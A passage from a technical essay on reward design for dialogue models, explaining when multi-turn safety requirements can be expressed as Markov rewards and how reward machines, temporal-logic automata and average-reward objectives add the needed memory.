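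Checking the neighbours is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal through a sequence of improvements, each in a single state. If the starting policy is unacceptable, the sequence has to pass through a neighbour before it reaches the acceptable set. That neighbour is at least as good as the starting policy and worse than the acceptable ones, so the starting policy must be worse than them too.

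In the two-part example, let V be the return that the two acceptable policies share. Step 3 requires V ≥ g₁ + g₂ + ε and V ≥ d₁ + d₂ + ε. The four rewards add up to 2V, so adding these inequalities gives 2V ≥ 2V + 2ε. So ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no suitable reward exists.

The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task, but someone still has to write the task down. Ten possible user messages with three possible replies to each give 59,049 deterministic policies, and real conversations have far more. This makes the algorithm more useful for testing a requirement on a toy conversation with a handful of states than for designing a language model's reward. The algorithm also assumes that rewards can be any number. If they can only be 0 or 1, as with a judge that passes or fails each turn, deciding whether a reward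 can produce a given ranking of policies is NP-hard in the version that Abel and colleagues analyse, so no efficient general method is known.

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another. Abel and colleagues construct two environments with the same states and actions, where an action that keeps the agent in place in one moves it in the other. A reward can express the same task in either environment, but no single reward expresses it in both. Their proof covers only rewards that depend on the state and not on the action, so it doesn't apply directly to a reward that scores replies. Still, developers who train on simulated users should not assume that a reward expressing a requirement for those users will also express it for real ones.

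#### How common are inexpressible tasks?

To see whether the counterexamples were rare, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks and ran the algorithm on them. Their standard environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and their standard task had two acceptable policies. They varied six properties of the environment and the task, testing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. Noticeably more tasks were expressible under the looser criterion than under the strict one. Tasks became harder to express as the number of acceptable policies grew and as those policies became less alike.

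The last trend has a simple explanation. Suppose that every policy eventually visits every state. If two policies are both optimal, then both of their replies are optimal in each state, so any mixture of the two is optimal as well. Two policies can be the only optimal ones only if they differ in a single state, which leaves no room for mixtures. With four states and three actions, each policy has 80 possible partners, and only 8 of them differ from it in just one state. In such an environment, only a tenth of random pairs would be expressible under the strict criterion. (Some policies in the randomly generated environments may never visit some states, so the measured proportions can differ.)

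The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to a few contrived examples, but these proportions don't estimate how many safety requirements a per-turn reward can express. Developers don't choose acceptable behaviour at random, and a per-turn reward can express the simplest prohibitions. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

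A second experiment, on the grid with the goal and the fire, compared a reward designed by the algorithm with an ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The robot sometimes slipped sideways, and the two acceptable policies were extremely cautious near the fire. With the designed reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy. The ordinary reward led to policies that were close to the acceptable ones but not identical. A sensible-looking reward can therefore encode a slightly different attitude to risk from the one its designer intended. The comparison is a little unfair, because the designed reward was built from the acceptable policies themselves.

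The 2021 theorem shows only that some environments have inexpressible tasks. Abel and Ho (2026), reviewing this work in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate it too strongly, as if every finite environment had one. A conversation with one turn and two possible replies is a counterexample, because a developer can reward the first reply, the second or both equally, which covers every possible set of acceptable policies.

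Abel and Ho also explain that Markov rewards remain standard despite these limits because they allow dynamic programming, in which an algorithm calculates the value of a state from the immediate reward and the values of the states that may follow. Their review lists several more expressive alternatives, including temporal logic and rewards with separate constraints.

### When does a Markov reward exist?

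The counterexamples show that some requirements have no Markov reward, but they don't give a general rule for recognising such requirements. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) provides one. In its setting, the agent repeatedly receives an observation and responds with an action. For a dialogue model, the observation is a user message and the action is a reply, so one step is one turn. The environment may react to everything that has happened so far, but the reward depends only on a single step. This fits a current-turn reward more closely than the setting of Abel and colleagues, who assume that the state contains everything needed to predict the next state.

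Bowling and colleagues start with a designer who compares lotteries over transcripts, where a lottery gives each of several transcripts some probability. They require these preferences to satisfy four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a designer who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
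- **Independence:** mixing X and Y in equal measure with the same third lottery doesn't change which of the two the designer prefers.
- **Continuity:** if Y lies between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

These conditions hold exactly when each transcript can be assigned a number u, called its utility, such that the designer always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. A designer violates continuity if they would never accept even a tiny chance of a completed pair in return for answering a harmless question.

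The four conditions already guarantee that some reward exists, but it may depend on the entire transcript. For a reward that depends only on the current turn, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single turn, let h and k be two possible continuations, and write t·h for the turn t followed by h. In the simplest case, the designer must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

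- a fair coin toss between t·h and k
- a fair coin toss between t·k and h

Both lotteries contain the same pieces and differ only in which continuation follows turn t. A designer who is indifferent between them judges that t adds the same value before either continuation. The general version replaces the fair coin with a weighted one, whose weights depend on a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1 that can differ for each kind of turn.

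Their Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ, both depending on one turn, such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

and the empty conversation has a utility of 0. The main step in the proof is short. Take k to be the empty conversation and write the fifth condition in terms of utilities. The result is u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and the reward r(t) is simply the utility of a conversation that consists of the turn t alone.

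#### An earlier turn can never reverse a later choice

Now compare two continuations after the same turn. Subtracting one version of the equation from the other removes r(t) and leaves

u(t·h) − u(t·k) = γ(t)[u(h) − u(k)]

If h is better than k on its own, then after t it is either still better or equally good, because γ(t) can't be negative. Applying the equation repeatedly gives the same result for any number of earlier turns, with the discounts multiplied together.

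In the two-part example, let t be the turn in which the model supplies A. Let h be a turn in which the user asks for B and the model supplies it, and let k be the same request with the model declining. On its own, h is better than k, but after t it should be worse, and this reversal would require a negative γ(t).

A developer can get closest by setting γ(t) = 0 once the model has supplied one part of the dangerous combination. Nothing after that turn counts, so supplying the second part neither raises nor lowers the model's return. A variable discount can therefore make the model indifferent to the combination, but can't make it avoid the combination. This approach also has a serious drawback, because insults, leaks and all other faults go unpenalized for the rest of the conversation.

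Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reach a similar equation from a condition they call memorylessness, which directly requires that the past never affect a comparison between possible futures. Their version replaces the discount with a positive multiplier that can be larger than 1, so an early turn can increase the weight of all later rewards. For example, the penalty for a careless reply could become ten times as large after a user discloses a crisis. If returns must also be plain sums of rewards, all the multipliers become 1.

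A larger multiplier still doesn't allow a reversal, and most multi-turn requirements involve one:

| Requirement | The reply | Fine or useful when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a standing instruction | Mentions the calories in a recipe | The user has given no instruction about them | The user asked the model earlier not to mention them |
| Answer within two further turns | Asks a clarifying question | The user has only just asked | The deadline has arrived |
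| At most two recommendations | Recommends the paid plan | The model has recommended it at most once | The model has already recommended it twice |
| Careful replies during a crisis | Gives a brisk answer about homework | There is no sign of a crisis | The user mentioned suicide three turns ago |

In every row, the latest exchange can look the same in both situations. "Never give out a home address" doesn't require the ranking of replies to reverse, because leaking the address is worse than not leaking it whatever came before. A developer can sometimes turn a difficult requirement into an easy one by applying it everywhere, such as by making every reply as careful as it would be in a crisis. Many users then get a worse answer because of something only a few of them said, as in the 1,000 conversations.

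### Do the counterexamples ask for something unreasonable?

Some of the tasks in the 2021 paper are open to objection because they depend on what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. In one task, the model never reaches the second of two states, but the only acceptable policy is one that would make a particular choice there. No reward can rank this policy above another that differs only in that state. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from the start. In their framework, a designer has to be indifferent between policies that produce the same distribution of transcripts.

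The objection is correct about the reward. Suppose two models behave identically, except that one refuses a request for B after the user has gotten A and the other complies. If no simulated user in training ever asks for B after getting A, the two models have the same average return under a current-turn reward. They would also have the same average return under a reward that used the whole transcript, because the situation in which they differ never occurs. The example therefore shows nothing about what is lost by leaving out earlier turns.

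The designer's preference can still be reasonable. Real users will eventually do things that simulated users never did, and a developer has good reason to care what the model would do then. The remedy is to include some simulated users who ask for both parts, which changes the environment but not the reward function.

The objection doesn't apply to the two-part example, because some users do ask for both parts, and the good and bad models then produce different transcripts. Bowling and colleagues discuss the equivalent example from Abel and colleagues and trace the failure to their fifth condition. They ask where such preferences "go wrong", which suggests that the designer is at fault.

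For a conversation, the choice of state is more plausibly at fault. A designer who violates transitivity has circular preferences, which are hard to defend, but one who violates temporal indifference may just be judging a reply by facts that the latest exchange leaves out. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that the present state contains all the information relevant to predicting the future, so it should also be enough for comparing possible futures. The latest exchange doesn't contain all that information, because it doesn't show whether the user already has part A.

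When preferences aren't memoryless, the state can be expanded to include more information about the past. One way to do this is with a reward machine, which, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), keeps enough memory to turn a history-dependent reward into a Markov one.

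## How much memory must be added to the state?

Most multi-turn requirements need much less memory than the whole transcript. To penalise careless replies during a crisis, a reward function only has to know whether a crisis is open, and the training program can update that fact after every turn:

open now = crisis now ∨ (¬resolved now ∧ open one turn ago)

The state is now the latest exchange plus one bit, *open*. If a user mentions suicide at turn three and asks about homework at turn six, *open* is still true, so the reward can penalise a brisk answer.

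In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues showed how to do this for any backward-looking formula. Each operator has a rule, like the one above for "since", that computes its current value from the current turn's facts and its value at the previous turn. For instance, "once *a*" is true if *a* is true now or "once *a*" was true at the previous turn. The state therefore only needs to record which parts of the formula were true at the previous turn. Because designing a small enough state by hand "requires considerable cleverness", their algorithm attaches this information to each state as a label.

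In the expanded process, each reply must lead to the same next states with the same probabilities as in the original, and each conversation must receive the same rewards. An optimal policy for the expanded process is then also optimal for the original, and standard algorithms can find it without searching through every mapping from histories to replies.

The same method works for tasks that have no Markov reward on the original state. For the model that may give doses in milligrams or millilitres but must not switch between them, the memory can hold the unit that the model used first, and the reward can be −1 for the first switch and 0 otherwise. Every model that keeps to one unit then has a return of 0, and every model that sometimes switches has a lower average return. A model that picks a unit at random at the start of each conversation and keeps to it is also optimal, which is harmless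 because no patient sees both units. For the robot that must keep moving in one direction, the memory holds the direction it chose first.

Memory also lets the reward function favor faster answers. Suppose a designer attaches +1 to each of three formulas. The formulas are true when the model answers a question the user asked one turn ago, at most two turns ago, and at most three turns ago, respectively. An answer after one turn then earns 3, an answer after two turns earns 2, and an answer after three turns earns 1. The state needs to hold only the number of turns since the question.

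### From formulas to automata

The truth of an LTLf formula can depend on turns that haven't happened yet. A program can still check the formula turn by turn, because every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, one of which is the starting state. After each turn, the machine's current state and the facts that are true determine its next state. Some states are marked as accepting, and a conversation satisfies the formula exactly when the machine ends in one of them.

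De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues turn such automata into rewards in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*. In the basic version, the model receives a formula's reward at every turn where the conversation so far satisfies the formula. They then distinguish four verdicts. A formula is permanently true or false if no continuation can change its truth value, and temporarily true or false if some continuation can.

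A designer can use these verdicts to enforce the lenient deadline in the medicine example. The formula is temporarily false while the model is still asking about doses. It becomes permanently false only when the deadline passes without an answer, so the designer can apply the penalty then. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, monitoring all four verdicts takes no more memory than monitoring satisfaction alone.

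Merging the automata of several formulas into one machine and removing redundant states can reduce the number of states exponentially. Suppose three rules penalise the first, second and third recommendation of a paid plan. Their separate automata have two, three and four states, which gives 24 combinations, but a single count from 0 to 3 contains the same information.

### The reward machine

A designer can also write the machine directly. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine over a set of tracked facts by the following parts:

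- a finite set U of machine states, with a starting state u₀ and possibly some terminal states F that end the episode
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of facts that are true at this turn
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives a number for that transition

A separate labelling function determines which facts are true at each turn. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function over states and actions, so a developer could grade replies by one set of criteria during a crisis and another the rest of the time.

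Even if the reward depends on history, it is Markov over the pair (s, u), where s is the original state and u is the machine state. A reward that is already Markov in s needs a machine with only one state.

In the two-part example, the original state is the latest exchange, and the facts are *a* (the reply supplies A) and *b* (the reply supplies B). The machine needs four states. Each table cell gives the next machine state and the reward.

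| Machine state | Reply supplies only A | Reply supplies only B | Reply supplies both | Reply supplies neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing out (start) | A out, +1 | B out, +1 | Violated, −2 | Nothing out, 0 |
| A out | A out, 0 | Violated, −3 | Violated, −3 | A out, 0 |
| B out | Violated, −3 | B out, 0 | Violated, −3 | B out, 0 |
| Violated | Violated, 0 | Violated, 0 | Violated, 0 | Violated, 0 |

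Here is the machine on three versions of the five-turn conversation, in which the user asks for A at turn one and for B at turn five:

| Turn | Gives A, gives B | Gives A, declines B | Declines A, gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: request for A | A out, +1 | A out, +1 | Nothing out, 0 |
| 2: recipe | A out, 0 | A out, 0 | Nothing out, 0 |
| 3: course | A out, 0 | A out, 0 | Nothing out, 0 |
| 4: garden shed | A out, 0 | A out, 0 | Nothing out, 0 |
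| 5: request for B | Violated, −3 | A out, 0 | B out, +1 |
| Return | −2 | 1 | 1 |

The exchange at turn five is the same in the first and last versions, but it earns −3 in one and +1 in the other. A reward that depends only on the current turn can't assign both values. Declining both requests has a return of 0, so the four outcomes are in the required order.

The table assumes that the model supplies only what the user asks for. Without that assumption, a model could get +1 by volunteering part A in a conversation about recipes. The designer can prevent this by adding a fact that records whether the user asked for the part, and giving the +1 only when that fact is true.

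The machine also ranks the three models from the 1,000 hypothetical conversations sensibly. Let p be the penalty for completing the pair, which is 3 in the table. The model that gives either part to anyone has a total return of 1,000 − 50p, the one that always refuses B has 525, and the one that gives B unless it has already given A has 1,000. The third model ranks first for any positive p, while the other two swap places at p = 9.5. This is the same exchange rate between completed pairs and needless refusals as before, but the developer no longer has to accept one error to avoid the other.

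### Penalising a conversation only once

A two-state machine is enough to correct the ranking of models that leak home addresses. It starts in "intact" and moves to "violated" at the first leak, with a reward of −1 for that transition and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, each conversation with a leak has a return of −1 and every other conversation has a return of 0, so

J = −P(the conversation contains at least one leak)

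The model that leaks ten addresses in 10% of its conversations now averages −0.1, and the one that leaks a single address in 50% averages −0.5. Ranking models by average return now gives the same order as ranking them by failure rate. A limit of one failed conversation in 10,000 becomes the condition J > −0.0001.

This method lets the model practise recovering from a violation, unlike a program that ends each training conversation at the first one. But it gives the model no reason to stop leaking after the first leak, so a developer could add a penalty of 0.01 for each further one. If a conversation has at most fifty turns and each turn counts as at most one leak, the total penalty for a failed conversation is then between 1 and 1.49. The reward still ranks two models correctly by failure rate if one rate is more than 1.49 times the other.

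*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a different rule. After a safety violation, the monitor outputs a fixed value, zero or negative, for the rest of the episode, to stop the agent from recovering a positive return. If the value is negative, the total penalty grows with the number of turns left, as it did for "once a ∧ once b", so a model can reduce it by delaying the harm.

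### The smallest memory that works

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a basic result about finite automata from the 1950s, gives the exact minimum number of states needed to do the job of each of these machines. Two histories can share a memory state only if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict after both. The minimum number of states is the number of groups into which this test divides all histories. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite machine works.

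A machine that is in the same state after two histories will also be in the same state after any continuation of both, so it must give the same verdict. Conversely, a designer can always build a machine with exactly one state per group of histories. For rewards, two histories belong to the same group if every continuation earns the same rewards after both.

In the two-part example, a history in which the model has supplied only A can share a state with the same history followed by talk of recipes. It can't share a state with a history in which the model has supplied only B, because supplying B next is a violation if the model has already supplied A but harmless if it has supplied only B. The test sorts histories into four groups, so the four-state machine is as small as possible.

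The table applies the test to several of the requirements stated earlier. Each count includes one state for "already violated".

| Requirement | What the memory holds | Minimum number of states |
|---|---|---|
| Never do X | Whether X has happened | 2 |
| Careful replies from a crisis until its resolution | Whether a crisis is open | 3 |
| Never both A and B | Which parts are out | 4 |
| Answer within k further turns | Turns left for the oldest open question | k + 2 |
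| At most k occurrences | The number so far | k + 2 |
| Keep n independent standing instructions | Which instructions are in force | 2ⁿ + 1 |
| Never contradict anything said earlier | Every claim so far | No finite number |

If the reward penalises every fault separately, the crisis requirement doesn't need the "violated" state. One bit to record the past trigger is then enough, as in the formula for *open*.

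Standing instructions need so many states because any combination of them may be in force. A user might have asked the model to avoid mentioning calories, to write in French and to use metric units, and may revoke each request separately. Any two combinations need separate states because some reply would break an instruction in one but not in the other. Ten instructions give 1,024 combinations and twenty give more than a million. But a program can record which of the twenty are in force with twenty bits, and a language model could read them as a short list. The number of states is a bigger problem for an algorithm that learns a separate value for each one.

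A ban on contradictions needs more memory. If a model may have made any of ten claims, the machine needs at least 1,024 states, because each set of claims makes a different set of denials contradictory. Each additional possible claim doubles that number. Users can always raise a new subject, so no fixed number of states is enough. A cap on conversation length would make the number finite, but far too large to be useful, and the designer would also have to list every possible claim as a tracked fact. In practice, a reward for this requirement needs the whole transcript or a growing record of the claims.

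Some requirements need more memory than a finite machine has, but only a single number in the state. For example, to recommend rivals' plans at least as often as its maker's, a model needs only the difference between the two counts. A finite machine can't store this difference because it has no upper limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues make the same point about unlimited counting and leave external memory to future work.

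### When a short formula needs a huge machine

The size of an automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of an LTLf formula, as De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) describes the translation in two steps, each of which can cause an exponential increase. The first step produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same facts. The second produces a deterministic automaton, which has a state for each set of states the first automaton might be in.

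For example, a customer-service model might be required not to end a conversation with a reply that matches an earlier one on five facts: whether it apologises, offers a refund, quotes a price, asks a question or links to a page. The LTLf formula is short because it needs only one clause per fact to compare an earlier reply with the last. But five facts allow 32 combinations, and the machine has to record which of them have already occurred, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. A sixth fact would add one clause to the formula and raise the number of possibilities to 2⁶⁴.

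Backward-looking formulas avoid the second exponential because each part needs at most one bit of memory, so a formula with m parts needs at most 2ᵐ states. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) notes that the two logics can still express the same requirements.

The smallest possible memory depends on the requirement, not on how the designer writes it. In the customer-service example, the backward-looking version needs a separate clause for each of the 32 combinations, and the machine is just as large. In the worst case, translating between the two logics makes a formula at least exponentially longer. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020), in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, therefore advise designers to write requirements in backward-looking form from the start. This suits crises and standing instructions, which can be defined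 briefly using "since".

Researchers disagree about how often the size of the automata is a problem. *DeepDFA* (2026) reports that automata from LTLf formulas are often quite small in practice, while Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, write that the translation typically produces large ones that are hard to interpret. The small counts in the table support *DeepDFA*'s finding for single requirements. Combining requirements multiplies the number of states, so ten independent requirements with four states each have 4¹⁰, or about a million, joint states. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues run several machines side by side and add up their weighted rewards, so a designer can still read and change each machine separately.

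### Learning faster with a machine

Reward machines can also speed up learning. Normally the learner receives only the reward for the action it took. If it also has access to the machine, it can calculate what reward that action would have produced in every other machine state.

Suppose that a user asks for part B before the model has supplied anything, and the model supplies it. The reward is +1. Under the machine, the same exchange would have earned −3 if the model had already supplied A, and 0 if it had already supplied B or the conversation had already been in violation. One exchange therefore gives four training examples, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experiences. They prove that Q-learning, a standard table-based algorithm, still converges to an optimal policy when it uses these experiences, provided that it tries every action in every state infinitely often.

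It is less clear that this would work for a language model that reads the whole transcript, because the −3 example would combine a note that A has been disclosed with a transcript in which the model never supplied it. The method also assumes that, given the original state and the action, the next state doesn't depend on the machine state. This assumption can fail when a conversation's state is only the latest exchange, because someone who already has A may react differently to receiving B. The method also needs an algorithm that can learn from examples the current policy didn't generate, which rules out some common ways of training language models.

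Another method, reward shaping, gives the learner intermediate rewards for progress through the machine. The developer assigns a value Φ to each machine state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Over an undiscounted conversation, the intermediate values cancel, leaving Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the developer sets Φ to 0 at the end of every conversation, every return changes by the same amount, so shaping preserves the whole ranking of transcripts and policies.

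Toro Icarte and colleagues also train a separate sub-policy for each transition in the machine. This can be fast but may settle on a worse solution. In their example, where a robot must take coffee to an office, the sub-policy for fetching coffee learns to go to the nearest coffee machine, even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. All of these methods use information that a reward function normally hides. However, the experiments used simulated control tasks, and the gains may not carry over to dialogue.

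### Who writes the machine?

Writing a reward machine by hand takes an expert, so researchers have begun to use language models to do it. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) give a model a description and an image of a task, and the model writes the machine, the code that detects the facts, and a short instruction for each machine state. A second model criticises the result over several rounds, and a human may correct it. The learner receives the machine's rewards and a numerical encoding of the current state's instruction, such as "pick up a blue key".

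A learner with these machines solved three difficult grid-world tasks, while the comparison methods made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, it learned to collect wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, which the same algorithm without the machine almost never managed. The results are averages over only three training runs.

Another experiment separated the effect of the rewards from that of the instructions. With only the rewards, the learner made progress on several tasks at once but struggled because it had no information about which stage it was in. It learned little from the instructions alone, but with both it still performed well on ten tasks. For a dialogue model whose context window no longer includes the first turn, this suggests putting the machine state into the prompt as well as using it to calculate the reward.

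Creus Castanver and colleagues also had models of various sizes write machines for 1,000 tasks and found that larger models produced syntactically correct ones much more reliably. But a syntactically correct machine could still fail to express a safety requirement, for example if it lacked the transition from "A out" to "violated". Finite machines are easy to check, however. Two facts allow four sets of facts per turn and only 1,024 five-turn conversations, so a program can test the machine on all of them. If the designer also has a formula, a program can check whether the machine and the formula agree on conversations of every length.

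#### Dividing the work between a judge and a machine

In *ARM-FM*, the code that detects facts relies on the environment's source code, which a conversation doesn't have. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, instead use a vision-language model to identify which facts are true in each image. They point out that such models are unreliable when they score a whole sequence, because an image may get a higher score just for appearing later. With a reward machine, the model processes only one image at a time, and the machine tracks the history. To limit the effect of the model's errors, the system also maintains a probability for each machine state. *RM-VLM* achieved higher success rates than other rewards based on vision-language models in a grid world, robotic manipulation and a 3D collection task.

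The same division might help in dialogue, where the safety classifiers that Guo and colleagues tested performed poorly even with the full history. A judge would only need to decide whether a reply supplies part A, and the machine would store the result. *SpecGuard* already combines tracked facts with temporal rules in this way, but it uses them to detect harmful conversations rather than to train the model that produces them.

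Other methods learn the structure of a machine from an agent's past runs. Parac and colleagues name three (ISA, FORM and Prob-IRM) and note that all of them need a labelling function. Rare harms pose a further difficulty. If no recorded conversation contains both A and B, the algorithm has no basis in the data for distinguishing "A out" from "nothing out", so the learned machine may omit the distinction that the requirement depends on.

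#### Facts with numbers and degrees

Yes-or-no facts can be awkward when a requirement involves quantities. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with statements about data, such as "the object is H123 and weighs less than 10". A general-purpose solver checks these statements, so the designer doesn't have to write a new detector for each one. A dialogue designer could write "the drug is paracetamol and the dose is above the patient's limit", though a program would still have to extract the drug and the dose from the text. The paper restricts the logic to a part that is easy to translate into automata, and tests it on continuous control tasks.

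Adalat and Belardinelli give each fact a degree of truth between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "not φ" is 1 minus the value of φ, "always" takes the lowest value over all turns, and "eventually" takes the highest. If a judge rates the care in three replies at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the value of "always careful" is 0.4. A model gets credit for improving its worst reply even if that reply remains imperfect, but none for improving the other two.

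For "never both", the monitor needs to store only the highest values of *a* and *b* so far. If the model has revealed part A to degree 0.6 and part B to degree 0.5, the formula's value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Adalat and Belardinelli report that the number of states and transitions in their monitors grows only linearly with the length of the formula, but this count excludes the stored values, which also take up memory.

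They compared these monitors with yes-or-no versions on 12 simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and three grid worlds designed to test safety. The graded monitors led to higher task completion on 11 of them. The largest difference, 94.8% against 4.8%, was on a task where the agent swings up a jointed arm. But the environments' original hand-written rewards did better than the graded monitors on nine of the 12 tasks, including two of the three safety grid worlds. On one of those grid worlds, completion was 96.8% with the hand-written rewards and 76.7% with the graded monitors.

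## What changes when a conversation has no fixed end?

Very little changes for an ordinary chat. If a conversation can last at most 200 turns, there are only finitely many sequences of tracked facts, so a finite reward machine can check any requirement on those sequences. The designer can still leave out discounting.

The end of a conversation is harder to define when an assistant keeps memory across sessions. If a designer joins all of a user's chats into one sequence, that sequence grows for as long as the user keeps the account. It is always finite, but theorists treat it as infinite so that their results don't depend on an arbitrary cut-off.

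### Requirements that no finite transcript settles

Suppose an assistant manages a user's recurring orders, and every request to stop an order must eventually be honoured:

always (stop → eventually honoured)

This is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which applies the operators of LTLf to infinite sequences. No finite part of the conversation can settle whether the formula is true, because the assistant may still honour any open request later, and the user may make a new request that the assistant never honours.

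Other requirements can be settled in one direction or both:

| Requirement | Can a finite transcript show that it is met? | Can a finite transcript show that it is broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the user's opening question within two turns | Yes | Yes |
| The user eventually reaches a human | Yes | No |
| Never supply both parts of the dangerous pair | No | Yes |
| Every request to stop is eventually honoured | No | No |

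All four are omega-regular, meaning a finite automaton can define each by which of its states recur forever. The last one needs only two states, "request open" and "nothing open", and the assistant meets it if the automaton is in "nothing open" infinitely often. That is as little memory as many requirements on finite chats need, but the difficulty is in turning "infinitely often" into a reward.

### A certain success later or a likely one now

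A user asks the assistant to cancel one of several similar orders. A careful policy checks the details for N turns and then always cancels the right order. A hasty policy cancels an order at once, but 10% of the time it picks the wrong one and never cancels the right one. For any N, the careful policy is more likely to meet the requirement.

If the assistant receives a reward of 1 for stopping the right order, with a discount factor of γ, the careful policy's return is γᴺ, where N is the number of turns it needs, and the hasty policy's return is 0.9. With γ = 0.99, the careful policy's return is 0.904 if N = 10 and 0.895 if N = 11, so it exceeds the hasty policy's return only if N is at most 10.

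| Discount factor | Largest N at which the careful policy wins |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 105 |
| 0.9999 | 1,053 |

Scaling up the reward doesn't help, because it multiplies both returns by the same factor. Enlarging the state doesn't help either, even if it lets the reward depend on the whole transcript.

The discounted ranking isn't obviously wrong. Few users would wait 1,000 turns for a cancellation to avoid a 10% risk of error, and "eventually" permits any delay. But a designer who chose γ = 0.99 because it made training stable has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that eleven turns is too long to wait to avoid that risk.

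### Can a program derive the reward from the requirement?

Ideally, a designer would write the formula and a program would translate it into a suitable reward. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines what this translation must achieve. The program receives the possible states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Every policy that is optimal under the reward must also maximise the probability of meeting the requirement, whatever the transition probabilities are.

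No discounted reward can favour the reply most likely to meet a requirement for all possible users, even when the requirement is as simple as "eventually *b*". The proof starts with reply X, which meets the requirement at once, and reply Y, which never does. The reward must favour X by some margin. Because of discounting, everything after some turn t is worth less than half of that margin. If the users change so that Y also succeeds for certain, but usually long after turn t, while X occasionally fails, Y becomes the better reply. The returns hardly change, however, so the reward still favours X. The proof also covers rewards that depend on the entire history.

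#### Replacing the discounted sum with an average

An alternative is to rank policies by their long-run average reward per turn:

average = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows

*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) describes average reward as a natural model for systems with "no prescribed terminal time", though harder to analyse than discounting. For "never both", a reward machine can give a reward of 1 at every turn until the model has supplied both parts, and 0 from then on. The long-run average is 1 for a conversation without a violation and 0 for one with a violation, however late it comes. The expected average is therefore the probability that the model never supplies both parts. Alur and colleagues show that the same approach works for every simple "always" or "eventually" requirement.

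The machine is essential because a long-run average is unaffected by anything that happens only finitely often. Suppose an assistant must tell each user exactly once that it is an AI. Under a reward that depends only on the current turn, an assistant that never says so has the same average as one that says so once and then behaves identically. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) use the equivalent example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once, and conclude that plain rewards fail here even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

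Even a machine can fail if it reads only tracked facts. Suppose the requirement is that *b* happens infinitely often. Any suitable machine must give a higher average reward when *b* happens at every turn than when it never happens. But if *b* happens only once every million turns, which still meets the requirement, the average can be almost as low as if it never happened. A policy with a 0.999 probability of producing *b* at every turn will then get a higher expected average reward than one that is certain to keep producing it, but only rarely.

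Le and colleagues found a translation that works for every omega-regular requirement, resolving a question that Alur and colleagues had left open. Their machine reads the actual states and actions and records every transition it observes. It gives a reward of 1 while the agent stays in a loop that, according to this record, would meet the requirement if repeated forever. If the agent deviates from the loop's actions, the machine gives no reward until the agent discovers a new transition.

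| How rewards are combined | What the reward may depend on | Which requirements a program can translate |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum | Anything, including the whole transcript | Not even every "eventually" or "always" requirement |
| Long-run average | The current state and reply | Not "exactly once" |
| Long-run average | A finite machine that reads tracked facts | "Always" and "eventually", but not "infinitely often" |
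| Long-run average | A finite machine that reads states and replies | Every omega-regular requirement |

The last row is of limited use for dialogue because the theorem assumes finitely many states, all fully visible, and the machine has to recognise when a state recurs. If the state is the whole transcript, it never recurs, because every turn makes the transcript longer. If the state is a short summary, the machine is finite but can be enormous. With four states and three possible replies, there are 48 possible transitions, so the record alone has 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible values.

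#### Translations without extra memory

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, explain why some earlier translations failed. They consider rewards that depend only on the requirement's automaton, with no additional memory, though the designer may tune parameters to the environment. If any mixture of optimal policies is also optimal, they show that no such translation works for all Rabin automata, a standard type that requires some states to be visited forever and others to eventually stop being visited.

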